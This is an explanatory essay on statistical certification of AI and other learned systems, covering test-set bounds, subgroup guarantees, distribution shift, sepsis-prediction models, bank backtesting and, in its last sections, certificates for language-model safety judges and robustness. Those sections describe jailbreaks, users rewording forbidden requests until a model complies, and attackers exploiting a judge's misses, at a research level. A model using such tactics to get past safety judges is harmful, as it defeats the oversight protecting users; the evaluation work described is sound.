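Engineers have several ways to claim a lower failure rate than failure-free testing alone would support, and each depends on an extra assumption. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Littlewood and others have since developed, starts from a limited statement of prior belief. An engineer might be 90% sure, from the design and earlier tests, that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The method then assumes the worst case consistent with that statement. If $\theta$ is the engineer's prior confidence that the rate is at most $\varepsilon$, then after $n$ miles without a death the probability that it is no higher than $d$ is at least

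$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-dn}}.$$

With $\theta$ at 90%, the car needs about 76 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence, instead of 275 million. With $\theta$ at 50%, it needs about 300 million, so a weak prior belief does not reduce the mileage required. For a target failure rate of one in a billion at 99% confidence, an engineer who is 90% sure that the rate is ten times lower still needs 2.7 billion failure-free cases. The method makes its assumptions explicit, but a regulator would have to ask where the 90% came from.

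**Redundancy** can make a system much more reliable if its parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe three separately written programs that vote on every output, so the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. Suppose each program fails once in a million runs, a rate that takes 4.6 million failure-free runs to show. If the programs run once a second, the system's hourly failure probability is about one in 100 million if their failures are independent, but could be as high as 1% if they aren't.

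It is hard to establish that separate versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder, so different programmers tend to go wrong on the same ones. Neural networks trained on similar data may well share mistakes in the same way. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini still see clear evidence that separate versions bring some gain over a single one. But a tester can't certify a large gain without very long tests. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure.

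A tester can also concentrate on dangerous cases. Suppose a landing aid can fail only when fog and low sun combine, which happens once in a million landings. To meet a target of one failure in a billion landings, it must fail in fewer than one in 1,000 of the landings with both fog and low sun. About 4,600 such landings without a failure would show this at 99% confidence. But the tester has to know how often the combination occurs and that the system never fails in ordinary weather. Without some other argument for the second point, the tester would again need billions of ordinary landings.

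The approach works best for systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system needing one decision a month could, in theory, be tested on enough cases in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. An emergency shutdown system might be tested nearly this quickly, but a flight computer that makes ten decisions a second can't be.

Simulation can supply billions of cases, but they are useful only if the simulator correctly identifies which ones end in failure. If it misses a failure in one case in a million, no number of runs can show that the failure rate is below one in a billion. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about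 how the software handles situations in which human drivers have fatal crashes. But the study can't reveal mistakes that only a computer would make, because it began with human crashes.

### Errors concentrated in a small group

An error that is common within a small group can be as hard to see in an average as a rare disaster. Suppose that 2% of the retina program's patients belong to one ethnic minority, and that the program is wrong about half of them but never about anyone else. Its overall error rate is then 1%. A certificate with a limit of 1.45% would be true, but it would guarantee only that the minority's error rate is below 72.5%, which is 1.45% divided by 2%.

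Counting the minority's errors separately helps only to a limited extent, because a random test of 2,000 patients would include only about 40 from the minority. That is enough to catch a program that is wrong half the time, but even if the program made no errors on those 40, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate for the minority would be about 7%.

A group-level certificate applies the binomial calculation to each group separately. To certify an error rate below 2% for the minority, the tester needs at least 149 of its members, and a sample that small allows no errors. A random sample would need about 7,450 patients to include that many, so recruiting directly from the group is much cheaper. A program that makes some errors needs a larger sample from the group. If its true error rate there were 1%, it would need roughly 1,000 cases to have an 80% chance of passing.

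The number of test cases needed grows with the number of groups. Five age bands, two sexes and six skin types make 60 groups. For all 60 limits to hold together at 95% confidence, each group needs 351 failure-free cases, or about 21,000 in total. Adding five yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient has diabetes or has had eye surgery, makes 1,920 groups and raises the total to about a million cases. Most of the increase comes from the number of groups, since the stricter confidence level for each group only raises the cases it needs from 351 to 523.

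With conformal prediction, the developer can also calibrate a separate cut-off for each group, so that the list of possible answers contains the right one at least 95% of the time in each. A group with fewer than 19 calibration cases gets a list of every possible answer, because a 5% error rate doesn't allow even one miss in so few cases. That list meets the guarantee but is of no use to the group's members.

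### Why nobody can certify every individual

Dividing patients into ever smaller groups can't eventually give each patient a useful guarantee without further assumptions. Vladimir Vovk proved this in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman published a related result in 2014. If no two individuals are exactly alike, no method can give every individual a useful guarantee that is valid for every possible source of cases.

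Suppose a method guarantees each patient a list that contains the right answer with 95% probability, and that for one patient the right answer is "no referral". Now imagine a second world that is identical except that she, and anyone whose photograph is almost identical to hers, does need a specialist. If that set of photographs is small enough, the calibration sample will almost certainly contain none of them, so the method receives the same data in both worlds and produces the same lists. To meet its guarantee in both, it has to include "no referral" at least 95% of the time and "refer" at least 95% of the time. At least 90% of her lists must therefore contain both answers, which gives her no information. Lei and Wasserman showed that when the answer is a number instead of a label, the range of possible values becomes infinitely wide on average.

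Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès and colleagues studied a weaker promise in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2021). It requires a method to be right 95% of the time in every group that makes up at least, say, 2% of patients, without anyone naming the groups in advance. They proved that such a method could do essentially no better than one that is right 99.9% of the time overall. Multiplying the permitted 5% error by the 2% share gives the remaining 0.1%. Dividing the overall limit by the size of the group, as in the retina example, is therefore close to the best anyone can do for groups that nobody has named.

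These results do not rule out group-level certificates, because those cover a fixed list of groups with enough cases in each. The results also depend on allowing the data to come from any possible source. A doctor would reasonably assume that two patients with nearly identical photographs usually need the same treatment, and under that assumption the data on one patient are evidence about the other. But the guarantee then depends on the assumption, and a certificate for individuals would have to state how similar two patients must be for the assumption to hold.

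### Consequences for discrimination and safety law

Anti-discrimination law can use group-level certificates because it already lists the characteristics it protects. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, for example, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin in employment. An employer therefore can't use the impossibility results to justify leaving groups defined by those characteristics untested. The EU AI Act already requires the technical file to give accuracy for specific groups, and adding an upper limit on each group's error rate would show how uncertain the result of a 40-person test is.

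Equal error rates don't establish equal treatment, however. A credit-scoring program might be wrong about 5% of applicants in each of two groups, mostly by refusing good borrowers in one and by accepting bad borrowers in the other. A certificate would therefore need separate limits for wrongful refusals. Even those limits wouldn't decide every legal claim. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), an employer used a written test that excluded Black candidates disproportionately, but then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white candidates overall. The US Supreme Court held that the overall result was no defence, because Title VII protects individuals. A good average for a group might fail as a defence for the same reason. But the law forbids unjustified disadvantage linked to a protected characteristic and doesn't promise each person a low chance of error, so the theorem doesn't make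 the law impossible to obey.

A strict rule on group limits could also harm the people it is meant to protect. A developer with too few test cases from a small group can't meet the threshold for that group, and the cheapest solution is to remove the group from the operational domain. The specimen certificate for the mole program covers only skin types I to III. Patients with darker skin would be safe from its mistakes but would get none of its benefits. A regulator could avoid this by making developers collect the missing cases, or by paying for a shared effort to recruit patients when no single company can find enough of them.

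Safety law can make more use of averages, because it aims to reduce total harm and a certificate can show that a system's common errors are rare enough. Preventing disasters requires other tools. The school bus recall didn't depend on Waymo's overall crash rate, since a regulator can act on a dangerous pattern of behaviour before it injures anyone. A law that demanded a certified failure rate of one in a billion would exclude every developer who relied on testing and favour those willing to make bold assumptions. The British nuclear rule is a better model. A law on certificates could likewise set the lowest failure rate that a developer may claim for a single learned system, perhaps one in 10,000, and require separate safeguards wherever the public needs more protection.

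## Does a certificate still hold when conditions change?

Separate safeguards can protect people from failures too rare to test for, but a certificate can also be wrong about ordinary cases. The binomial calculation assumes that future cases come from the same source as the test cases. That assumption can fail when a hospital buys new cameras or treats different patients after a merger, so critics object that certificates are too narrow to be worth requiring. They are right that a certificate alone gives no limit on the failure rate for a new source. How much this matters depends on how large the changes are and whether anyone notices them in time.

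### How far a shift can raise the error rate

Call the certified source $P$ and the new one $Q$. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of cases:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_{A}\,|P(A)-Q(A)|,$$

where a case is an input together with its correct answer. For any loss between 0 and 1,

$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

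The proof is short when each output is either right or wrong. Let $A$ be the set of cases that the system gets wrong. The error rate under each source is the probability of $A$, so the two error rates can't differ by more than the largest difference in probability for any set. If that largest difference is 5 percentage points, a system with a certified limit of 2% could have an error rate of up to 7% after the shift.

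That worst case happens only if the shift replaces patients whom the program gets right with patients whom it gets wrong. If a new group instead replaces a random 5% of patients, and the program is wrong about 20% of the new group, the overall error rate rises from 2% to 2.9%.

Real shifts can be much larger. *NeuroPlast* (2026) took a skin-cancer network trained on photographs from Vienna and tested it, without retraining, on a separate collection from Barcelona. The network's error rate rose from 18.3% to 34.8%, and the share of melanomas it detected fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. By the inequality, the two collections must be at least about 16 points apart.

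The distance can also be large when the program is as accurate as before. If a new camera leaves a faint but recognisable mark on every photograph, the two sources have no photographs in common, so the distance is 100% and the limit guarantees nothing.

### Why nobody knows the distance in advance

Measuring the distance between the original and new settings requires data from the new setting, which the developer doesn't have when it applies for the certificate. Even with that data, nobody can estimate the total variation distance from a finite sample without further assumptions, as Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) explain in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*. For example, two samples of detailed photographs will have no picture in common whether or not they come from the same source.

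Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, use a weaker distance, which counts only the differences that could matter to the family of models in use. A developer can estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish old photographs from new ones. If the classifier does badly, the sources are close. This takes photographs from both settings but no diagnoses. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

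$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + \tfrac12 \hat d + 4\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \lambda.$$

Here $\hat d$ is the estimated distance (on a scale from 0 to 2), $V$ is the VC dimension of the family, and $m$ is the number of photographs from each source. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of errors on the old and new sources that any single model in the family could achieve.

Two of these terms limit the bound's usefulness. For a tiny family with a VC dimension of 10, and 10,000 photographs from each source, the square-root term alone adds 57 percentage points at 95% confidence. The other term, $\lambda$, depends on the correct answers in the new setting. If a new clinic refers patients at an earlier stage of eye disease, its photographs might look exactly like the old ones, so the estimated distance would be zero even though the right answer for some of them has changed. The clinic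 cannot detect this change from photographs without diagnoses, however many it has. If it collects the diagnoses, it can compute a new test-set bound, which will be far tighter.

### Reweighting and worst-case limits

Developers can sometimes adapt an old test to a new setting by reweighting its results. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 patients in the retina program's test were over 70 and accounted for 12 of its 20 errors. The error rate was 3% for these patients and 0.5% for the younger ones. At a new clinic, 60% of patients are over 70, so the expected error rate is 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 0.5%, or 2.0%, twice the original rate. Combining separate limits for the two age groups gives an upper limit of about 3.5% at 95% confidence, compared with 1.45% for the original clinics.

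This calculation assumes that the program does as well on older patients at the new clinic as it did on older patients in the test. It also assumes that someone knows the new clinic's age mix, and that the test included every kind of patient the clinic treats.

A study of four Boston hospitals in the same health system shows how the main assumption can fail. In *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, Ren, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict which psychiatric patients would be readmitted within 30 days. They measured performance with the F1-score, which combines the share of readmissions a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. The score averaged 0.661 at the hospital where a model was trained and 0.616 at the others. Reweighting the training data to resemble the new hospital's patients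 barely helped.

One likely reason is that the same facts about a patient predicted readmission differently at different hospitals. For example, a longer stay went with higher odds of readmission at two hospitals and lower odds at a third. Reweighting can give long-stay patients more influence, but it can't correct for that difference. Most of the models were weak even at their own hospital, though, so the study isn't a strong test of reweighting in general.

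A worst-case certificate covers every source within a chosen distance of the old one, so nobody has to describe the new setting. If that distance is 5 percentage points, the retina program's error limit would be 6.45%. The certificate could instead assume that no type of case becomes more than, say, three times as common. The error rate could then at most triple, so the limit would be 4.35%. This second rule gives accurate programs lower limits, but it doesn't cover types of patient who were absent from the original source.

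Someone has to choose the radius, and no test at the old clinics can show that the new ones will stay inside it. The calculation still shows how much safety margin a program has. If the acceptance threshold is 2%, a program with a limit of 1.45% has room for a worst-case shift of only 0.55 points.

### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model in 2018 that uses patients' records to score their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the ROC curve between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

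Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on records from the University of Michigan's hospital system, covering 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert.

| Result at Michigan | Figure |
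|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 (7%) |
| Area under the curve | 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64) |
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 (18%) |
| Sepsis cases with no alert | 1,709 (67%) |
| Sepsis cases that the model flagged and doctors had not treated in time | 183 (7%) |

About 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine eight of them to find one case. The model added little to what doctors already did, because it flagged only 183 patients whose antibiotics were late.

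The confidence interval is too narrow for luck in the selection of patients to explain the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, who attributes the gap to the definition of sepsis. Epic relied on billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and left out scores from after treatment had begun. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition mattered less to patients.

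The case therefore only partly supports the narrowness objection. A certificate computed from Epic's data could have been valid and tight even though the model was poor for Michigan's doctors. But if the certificate had included an entry for the correct answers, like the specimen for the mole program, a buyer could have seen that those answers came from billing codes. Buyers could not see this from an area under the curve reported without such an entry.

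### Sepsis models since 2021

Epic released a second version of its sepsis predictor in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it first. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old version, which is not tuned to any site, ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

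Even the tuned version performed differently from hospital to hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a cut-off score of 14 and MetroHealth needed 35. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used MetroHealth's cut-off. When each hospital's cut-off was set to catch 60% of cases, 13% of the patients flagged at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 26% at the hospital in Portland, Oregon. The researchers suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when it begins before the patient arrives, which was more common at MetroHealth, and harder to predict in hospitals that take the most complicated patients.

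The figures also leave out patients who had no reliable score from the model. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, this applied to 30% of sepsis patients. A certificate would have to count them as missed or state plainly that it excludes them.

The model's measured performance still depends as much on the definition of sepsis as on the hospital. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran one tuned copy of the second version on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals. Its area under the curve was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions they applied to the same patients.

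Some models still perform well when moved to a new site. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) took a sepsis model built at Duke Health and tested it in the emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health. Across 205,005 visits, the area under the curve was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites. A buyer can't tell in advance whether a model will perform well at a new site, as Duke's did, or poorly, as Epic's first version did, which is a good reason to require a local test before relying on a certificate from elsewhere.

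### Predictions that change what happens

Sometimes the system itself changes the conditions. A program that predicts who will die may influence who receives treatment, whereas a program that finds eye disease in photographs doesn't alter the disease.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer. It uses a model to select those likely to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients needed it most.

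To see what happens to the error rate, suppose the model assesses 1,000 patients with slow-growing tumours and 1,000 with fast-growing ones, and predicts that only those with slow-growing tumours will survive for six months.

| | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| Only slow-growing tumours treated | 600 | 200 | 30% |

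After the hospital adopts the model, 200 more people die but the model becomes more accurate, so a regulator who monitored only the error rate would see an improvement.

A useful system can also appear to be getting worse, because if an alert leads a doctor to prevent the predicted emergency, the record will show a false alarm. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, warn that such interventions distort the outcomes hospitals use to evaluate a model. In a well-calibrated model, a predicted risk of 30% comes true for 30% of the patients who receive it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to act on it, it has not changed anyone's outcome. Their proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no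 one.

Sepsis models also have a form of this problem, because the standard definition of sepsis depends partly on whether a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, although the rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals switched to the new version. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from doctors during the test.

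A certificate for a predictive system should state whether anyone acted on the predictions during the test. A hidden test gives a reliable error rate for conditions before the system was in use, but it takes a trial to find out whether patients do better once doctors use it.

### Monitors, expiry dates and updates

The simplest remedy for shift is to check each new case against the certified operational domain. Software can detect an unfamiliar camera, a blurred photograph or a patient outside the certified age range, and send the case to a specialist. It can also compare this month's photographs with the test photographs. These checks don't need diagnoses, so they work immediately. They can't detect a change in the right answers, such as one caused by the clinic referring patients earlier, and they may flag a new camera that does no harm.

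Monitoring actual errors is more reliable but slower. According to *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a model's predictions of 30-day survival can't be checked for a month, and predictions of a second cancer may take far longer to check. The paper suggests monitoring a quicker substitute, such as five-day survival. Waiting doesn't reveal every error. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't learn whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a dermatologist who leaves a mole in place has no tissue to examine. Finding these errors requires checking a random sample of the cases that the system turned down or cleared.

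An expiry date limits how long a gradual change can go unnoticed, but statistics can't determine the date. If a hospital changes its referral rules two days after a one-year certificate begins, patients are unprotected for almost the whole year. Expiry dates work best as a backup where monitoring fails.

Each update creates a new system, which needs fresh test cases. Suppose that a developer releases twelve updates in a year, each slightly worse than the threshold, and tests each at 95% confidence. The chance that at least one passes by luck can be as high as 46%. To keep that chance below 5% for the whole year, the developer must run every test at about 99.6% confidence. For a threshold of 2%, this raises the minimum number of error-free cases per update from 149 to 272. Local tuning also multiplies the work, because the 95 organisations that used Epic's second version in August 2025 could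 have had 95 different models, each needing its own certificate.

The FDA handles updates through predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in 2022. A device's maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. These plans suit generalisation certificates well, because they could set the error threshold, the source of test cases and the confidence level for every future version. The FDA then has to trust the maker to run the tests honestly, since it doesn't review each result before release.

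The EU AI Act has a similar rule. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but if a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in its original file don't count as substantial. Article 72 also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life, under a written plan. It doesn't specify a number of cases, a method or an error rate at which the provider has to act. In *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, Okunola similarly complains that American and European health regulators urge hospitals and companies to monitor their models but don't specify how to detect a decline.

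Companies seem to plan little surveillance after release unless they have a specific duty to do so. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved AI health products came with a plan for it.

### How banks check their forecasts

Since the 1990s, banking regulators have had a specific rule for checking the models that many banks build to forecast how much they could lose on their trading in a day. The forecast, called value at risk, affects how much capital a bank must hold and should be high enough to cover the loss on 99% of days. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) requires each bank to count its exceptions, the days on which it lost more than the forecast. Every quarter, the bank reports the count for the past twelve months, or about 250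 trading days.

An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions. The Committee defined a green zone for 0 to 4, a yellow zone for 5 to 9 and a red zone for 10 or more. It calculated the chance of each number with the binomial formula, the same one that a test-set bound uses:

| True share of days with an exception | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
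| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

No single cut-off would work well. A cut-off at five exceptions would reject about 11% of accurate models, while a cut-off at ten would accept 78% of models that produce exceptions at three times the intended rate. The Committee therefore made the response depend on the strength of the evidence. In the green zone, nothing happens. In the yellow zone, the multiplier that turns the forecast into a capital requirement generally rises from 3 to between 3.4 and 3.85, unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the multiplier rises to 4 almost automatically, and the bank must start improving the model immediately. Later rules from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) keep the same ranges but use multipliers from 1.5 to 2.

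The backtest is much more lenient than a generalisation certificate, because it leaves a model in use until there is good evidence against it, while a certificate requires good evidence that a system works before it can be used. A bank with four exceptions stays in the green zone, although the exact upper limit on its true exception rate is about 3.6% at 95% confidence. Even with no exceptions, the limit is 1.2%, so no bank could certify a rate of 1% from 250 days. The two complement each other, because a developer can collect a large sample once, before release, and a user can run a smaller check every year.

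The Committee acknowledged the check's weaknesses. The calculation assumes that exceptions are independent, but a market crisis can cause many within a few weeks. In extraordinary circumstances, supervisors may treat these as one event and ask the bank to update its model quickly. That is a reasonable way to judge the model, but a bank most needs its capital during a crisis. The count also ignores the size of each loss, so a loss just beyond the forecast counts the same as a ruinous one, though supervisors can take the difference into account. Trading during the day and fee income can distort the comparison, because the forecast assumes that the bank holds the same investments until the next day. The check is also slow, since a model whose true exception rate jumps to 5% takes about 100 trading days on average to produce five exceptions.

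Banks learn the correct answer every evening at no extra cost, but a clinic using the retina program would have to pay a specialist to re-examine randomly chosen patients, including those the program cleared. If the program's expected error rate is 1% and the specialist checks 250 patients a year, the Committee's table applies unchanged, and the clinic would have a 44% chance of staying in the green zone after the error rate had doubled. With 1,000 patients and an alarm at 15 errors, that chance falls to about 10%, with about an 8% chance of a false alarm. A small clinic could share the cost by pooling its checks with others that use the same version and camera, as long as someone also looks at each clinic's own errors, since a pooled count can hide a failure at one of them.

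## Can language models and AI agents be certified?

The binomial calculation works for any system whose errors someone can count on a random sample. For the retina program, a specialist can re-examine 250 of a clinic's patients and say whether the program was right about each of them. Errors are much harder to count for a general language model, which answers questions, writes code and drafts letters for anyone who types in a request, or prompt. They are harder still to count for an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser or an email account. For both kinds of system, people disagree about what to sample and what counts as an error.

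A chatbot's users include schoolchildren, programmers and people in distress, and the mix keeps changing, so its developer can't list them the way a clinic can list its patients. Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that safe behaviour depends on the user, the task and the setting, which developers can't list in advance when they train a model. Test designers can't list them in advance either.

The outputs are also open-ended. Two careful lawyers may disagree about whether a summary of a contract leaves out something important. According to *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), a computer can prove that an output has a precisely stated property, for instance that a score computed from a document's claims is exactly 82.3%. Proving that a legal brief is sound would require a formal description of the world, which the paper does not attempt.

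A guarantee for each step of an agent's task becomes much weaker over a long task. If each step is guaranteed a 99% chance of going right, the guarantee for 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) derives a tighter limit for conversations, but only against attackers who make small changes to the numerical form in which the model receives text. A simpler remedy is to count the whole task as one case, so that the number of steps no longer affects the calculation, but long tasks are expensive to run and mark.

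Some users keep rewording a forbidden request until the model complies, so its average performance on ordinary prompts is a poor guide to how it will handle theirs. Worst-case guarantees exist, but they are narrow and take a lot of computation. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies a defence against limited alterations to a given harmful prompt. It uses a million samples for each of 50 prompts, and the full set of tests took about two weeks on eight high-end processors. Its 99% confidence applies to each prompt separately, so the confidence that all 50 guarantees hold could be as low as 50%.

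Finally, developers replace their models often, and each version is a new system.

### A certificate for a safety judge

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, by Tom Lamb, Philip Torr and Tim Rudner, avoids several of these difficulties by certifying a judge, a language model that labels another model's outputs as safe or unsafe so that a company can block the unsafe ones. The certificate does not cover the other model, the generator. The judge gives one of two answers for each output, so its errors are easy to count.

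The method starts with a fixed generator and a fixed source of prompts. The generator answers a random sample of prompts, and people label each prompt-answer pair as safe or unsafe. The developer adapts an existing judge to the labelled pairs by training a small set of extra numbers, called an adaptor. The developer then uses the same pairs to compute a PAC-Bayes bound on the judge's true error rate, which is the share of all pairs from this generator and prompt source on which the judge's label would differ from people's.

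As in Lotfi and colleagues' bounds for compressed networks, the penalty depends on how many bits it takes to write the adaptor down. The existing judge costs nothing, because its developers fixed it before anyone drew the sample. An adaptor with a description of $b$ bits has a penalty of at most

$$\left(b + \lfloor\log_2 b\rfloor + 2\lfloor\log_2(\lfloor\log_2 b\rfloor+1)\rfloor + 1\right)\ln 2$$

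nats, where the brackets mean rounding down. The terms after $b$ cover the cost of stating how long the description is. A short description leaves the adaptor little room to memorise the training pairs.

One of the judges, Llama Guard 3 8B, has 32 layers. The smallest adaptor stores one adjustable two-bit number per layer, or 64 bits in all. In an earlier design, each layer also needed a 16-bit scale to convert the stored number into an adjustment, which added 512 bits for a total of 576. Lamb, Torr and Rudner use a single scale for all the layers, which reduces the total to 80 bits and the penalty from about 410 nats to 63.

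The saving matters most when labelled pairs are scarce. With a training error of 15% and 792 pairs, it lowers the upper limit from about 65% to 34%. With 300,567 pairs, it lowers the limit only from 17.0% to 15.8%. (Both calculations leave out a few extra bits for the random seed and other settings.)

The experiments covered five judges and four public benchmarks. Each cell below gives the judge's error on separate test cases, followed by its certified limit at 95% confidence. The number in a judge's name is its size in billions of parameters.

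| Benchmark (training cases) | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Llama Guard 3 1B | Qwen3Guard 4B | Llama Guard 3 8B | Qwen3Guard 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida (792) | 16.8% / 36.7% | 20.4% / 39.5% | 17.3% / 36.1% | 14.3% / 38.2% | 15.8% / 36.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation (1,344) | 15.8% / 25.8% | 20.2% / 30.5% | 14.9% / 29.8% | 13.4% / 25.9% | 14.3% / 26.5% |
| Aegis (28,984) | 17.7% / 18.6% | 28.2% / 32.2% | 13.9% / 22.7% | 17.6% / 23.5% | 15.1% / 17.8% |
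| BeaverTails (300,567) | 16.8% / 17.4% | 21.3% / 22.6% | 16.5% / 17.4% | 18.2% / 20.0% | 16.2% / 16.9% |

On the largest benchmark, every limit is within two percentage points of the test error, which is very tight for a limit computed from training data on a network with billions of parameters. The limits can be this tight because the existing judge is already capable and has little left to learn. Ordinary adaptors took between 0.8 and 28 million bits on the same benchmark, and their limits were vacuous on all four benchmarks.

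The small adaptors are less accurate, however. On Egida, the best ordinary adaptor for Qwen3Guard 8B got 9.7% of the 196 test cases wrong, compared with 15.8% for the certified one. A plain test-set bound also gives a tighter limit on the error rate here than the certificate does. The certified adaptor's 31 errors give an exact upper limit of about 21%, compared with the certificate's 36%. The ordinary adaptor's 19 errors give a limit of about 16%, even after a correction for picking the best of six versions on those cases.

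Lamb, Torr and Rudner make a similar comparison. Test-set limits become tighter than their method's once the developer holds out about 10% of the training cases on the two small benchmarks, or about 1% on Aegis. Their method gives tighter limits when the developer can spare fewer cases than that.

### What voids the judge's certificate

The certificate lapses if the company changes the generator, the settings that control how it picks words, its standing instructions or the mix of prompts. This makes the published limits hard to use directly. The answers in BeaverTails came from Alpaca-7B and those in Aegis from Mistral-7B, both far older than the models companies deploy now. The Egida answers came from ten models together, and a limit for the mixture does not apply to any one of them. Certifying an existing adaptor for a new source takes only one run over a sample from that source, but people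 have to label the sample first.

The source may include attacks. Egida, for example, consists of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. But if attackers discover which jailbreaks the judge misses, they will send more of those, which will change the source.

The certification sample must also not have been used to build the existing judge. Lamb, Torr and Rudner know of no such use, but the benchmarks are public, and only the companies that trained the judges could rule it out.

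Like the mole program, the judge needs separate limits for its two kinds of mistake, here harmful answers missed and harmless answers blocked. A limit on its overall error rate also reveals little about the generator. Every harmful answer is either flagged or misjudged, so

$$\Pr(\text{harmful}) \le \Pr(\text{flagged}) + \Pr(\text{judge wrong}).$$

With the best limit in the table, 16.9%, this sum can't certify a harm rate below 16.9%, even if the judge flags nothing.

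### Certificates for bias and harmful conversations

Other researchers certify generators directly, on prompts drawn from a source they construct. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a model treats groups of people alike. Each case is a set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as men or women. The researchers put a random prefix, such as a scrambled mixture of known jailbreaks, in front of each set and used an automatic detector to check the answers for bias. They drew 50 prefixes for each set and computed a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, which took a minute or two.

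On 250 sets about professions, GPT-4 gave unbiased answers 99.8% of the time without a prefix. With the jailbreak mixtures, the average interval was 80% to 96% for GPT-4 and 22% to 42% for Mistral-7B, a smaller model. These intervals apply only to those sets and that method of generating prefixes. Refusals count as unbiased, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The intervals also don't account for the detector's errors, though it agreed with human judgement in only 76% of cases.

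Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, certified whole conversations. They generated 100 related questions for each of 68 scenarios involving chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime. They drew random sequences of these questions using several methods, such as moving between similar questions or backing off after a refusal. For each scenario and method, they held 50 conversations with the model and used GPT-4o to judge whether any answer was harmful.

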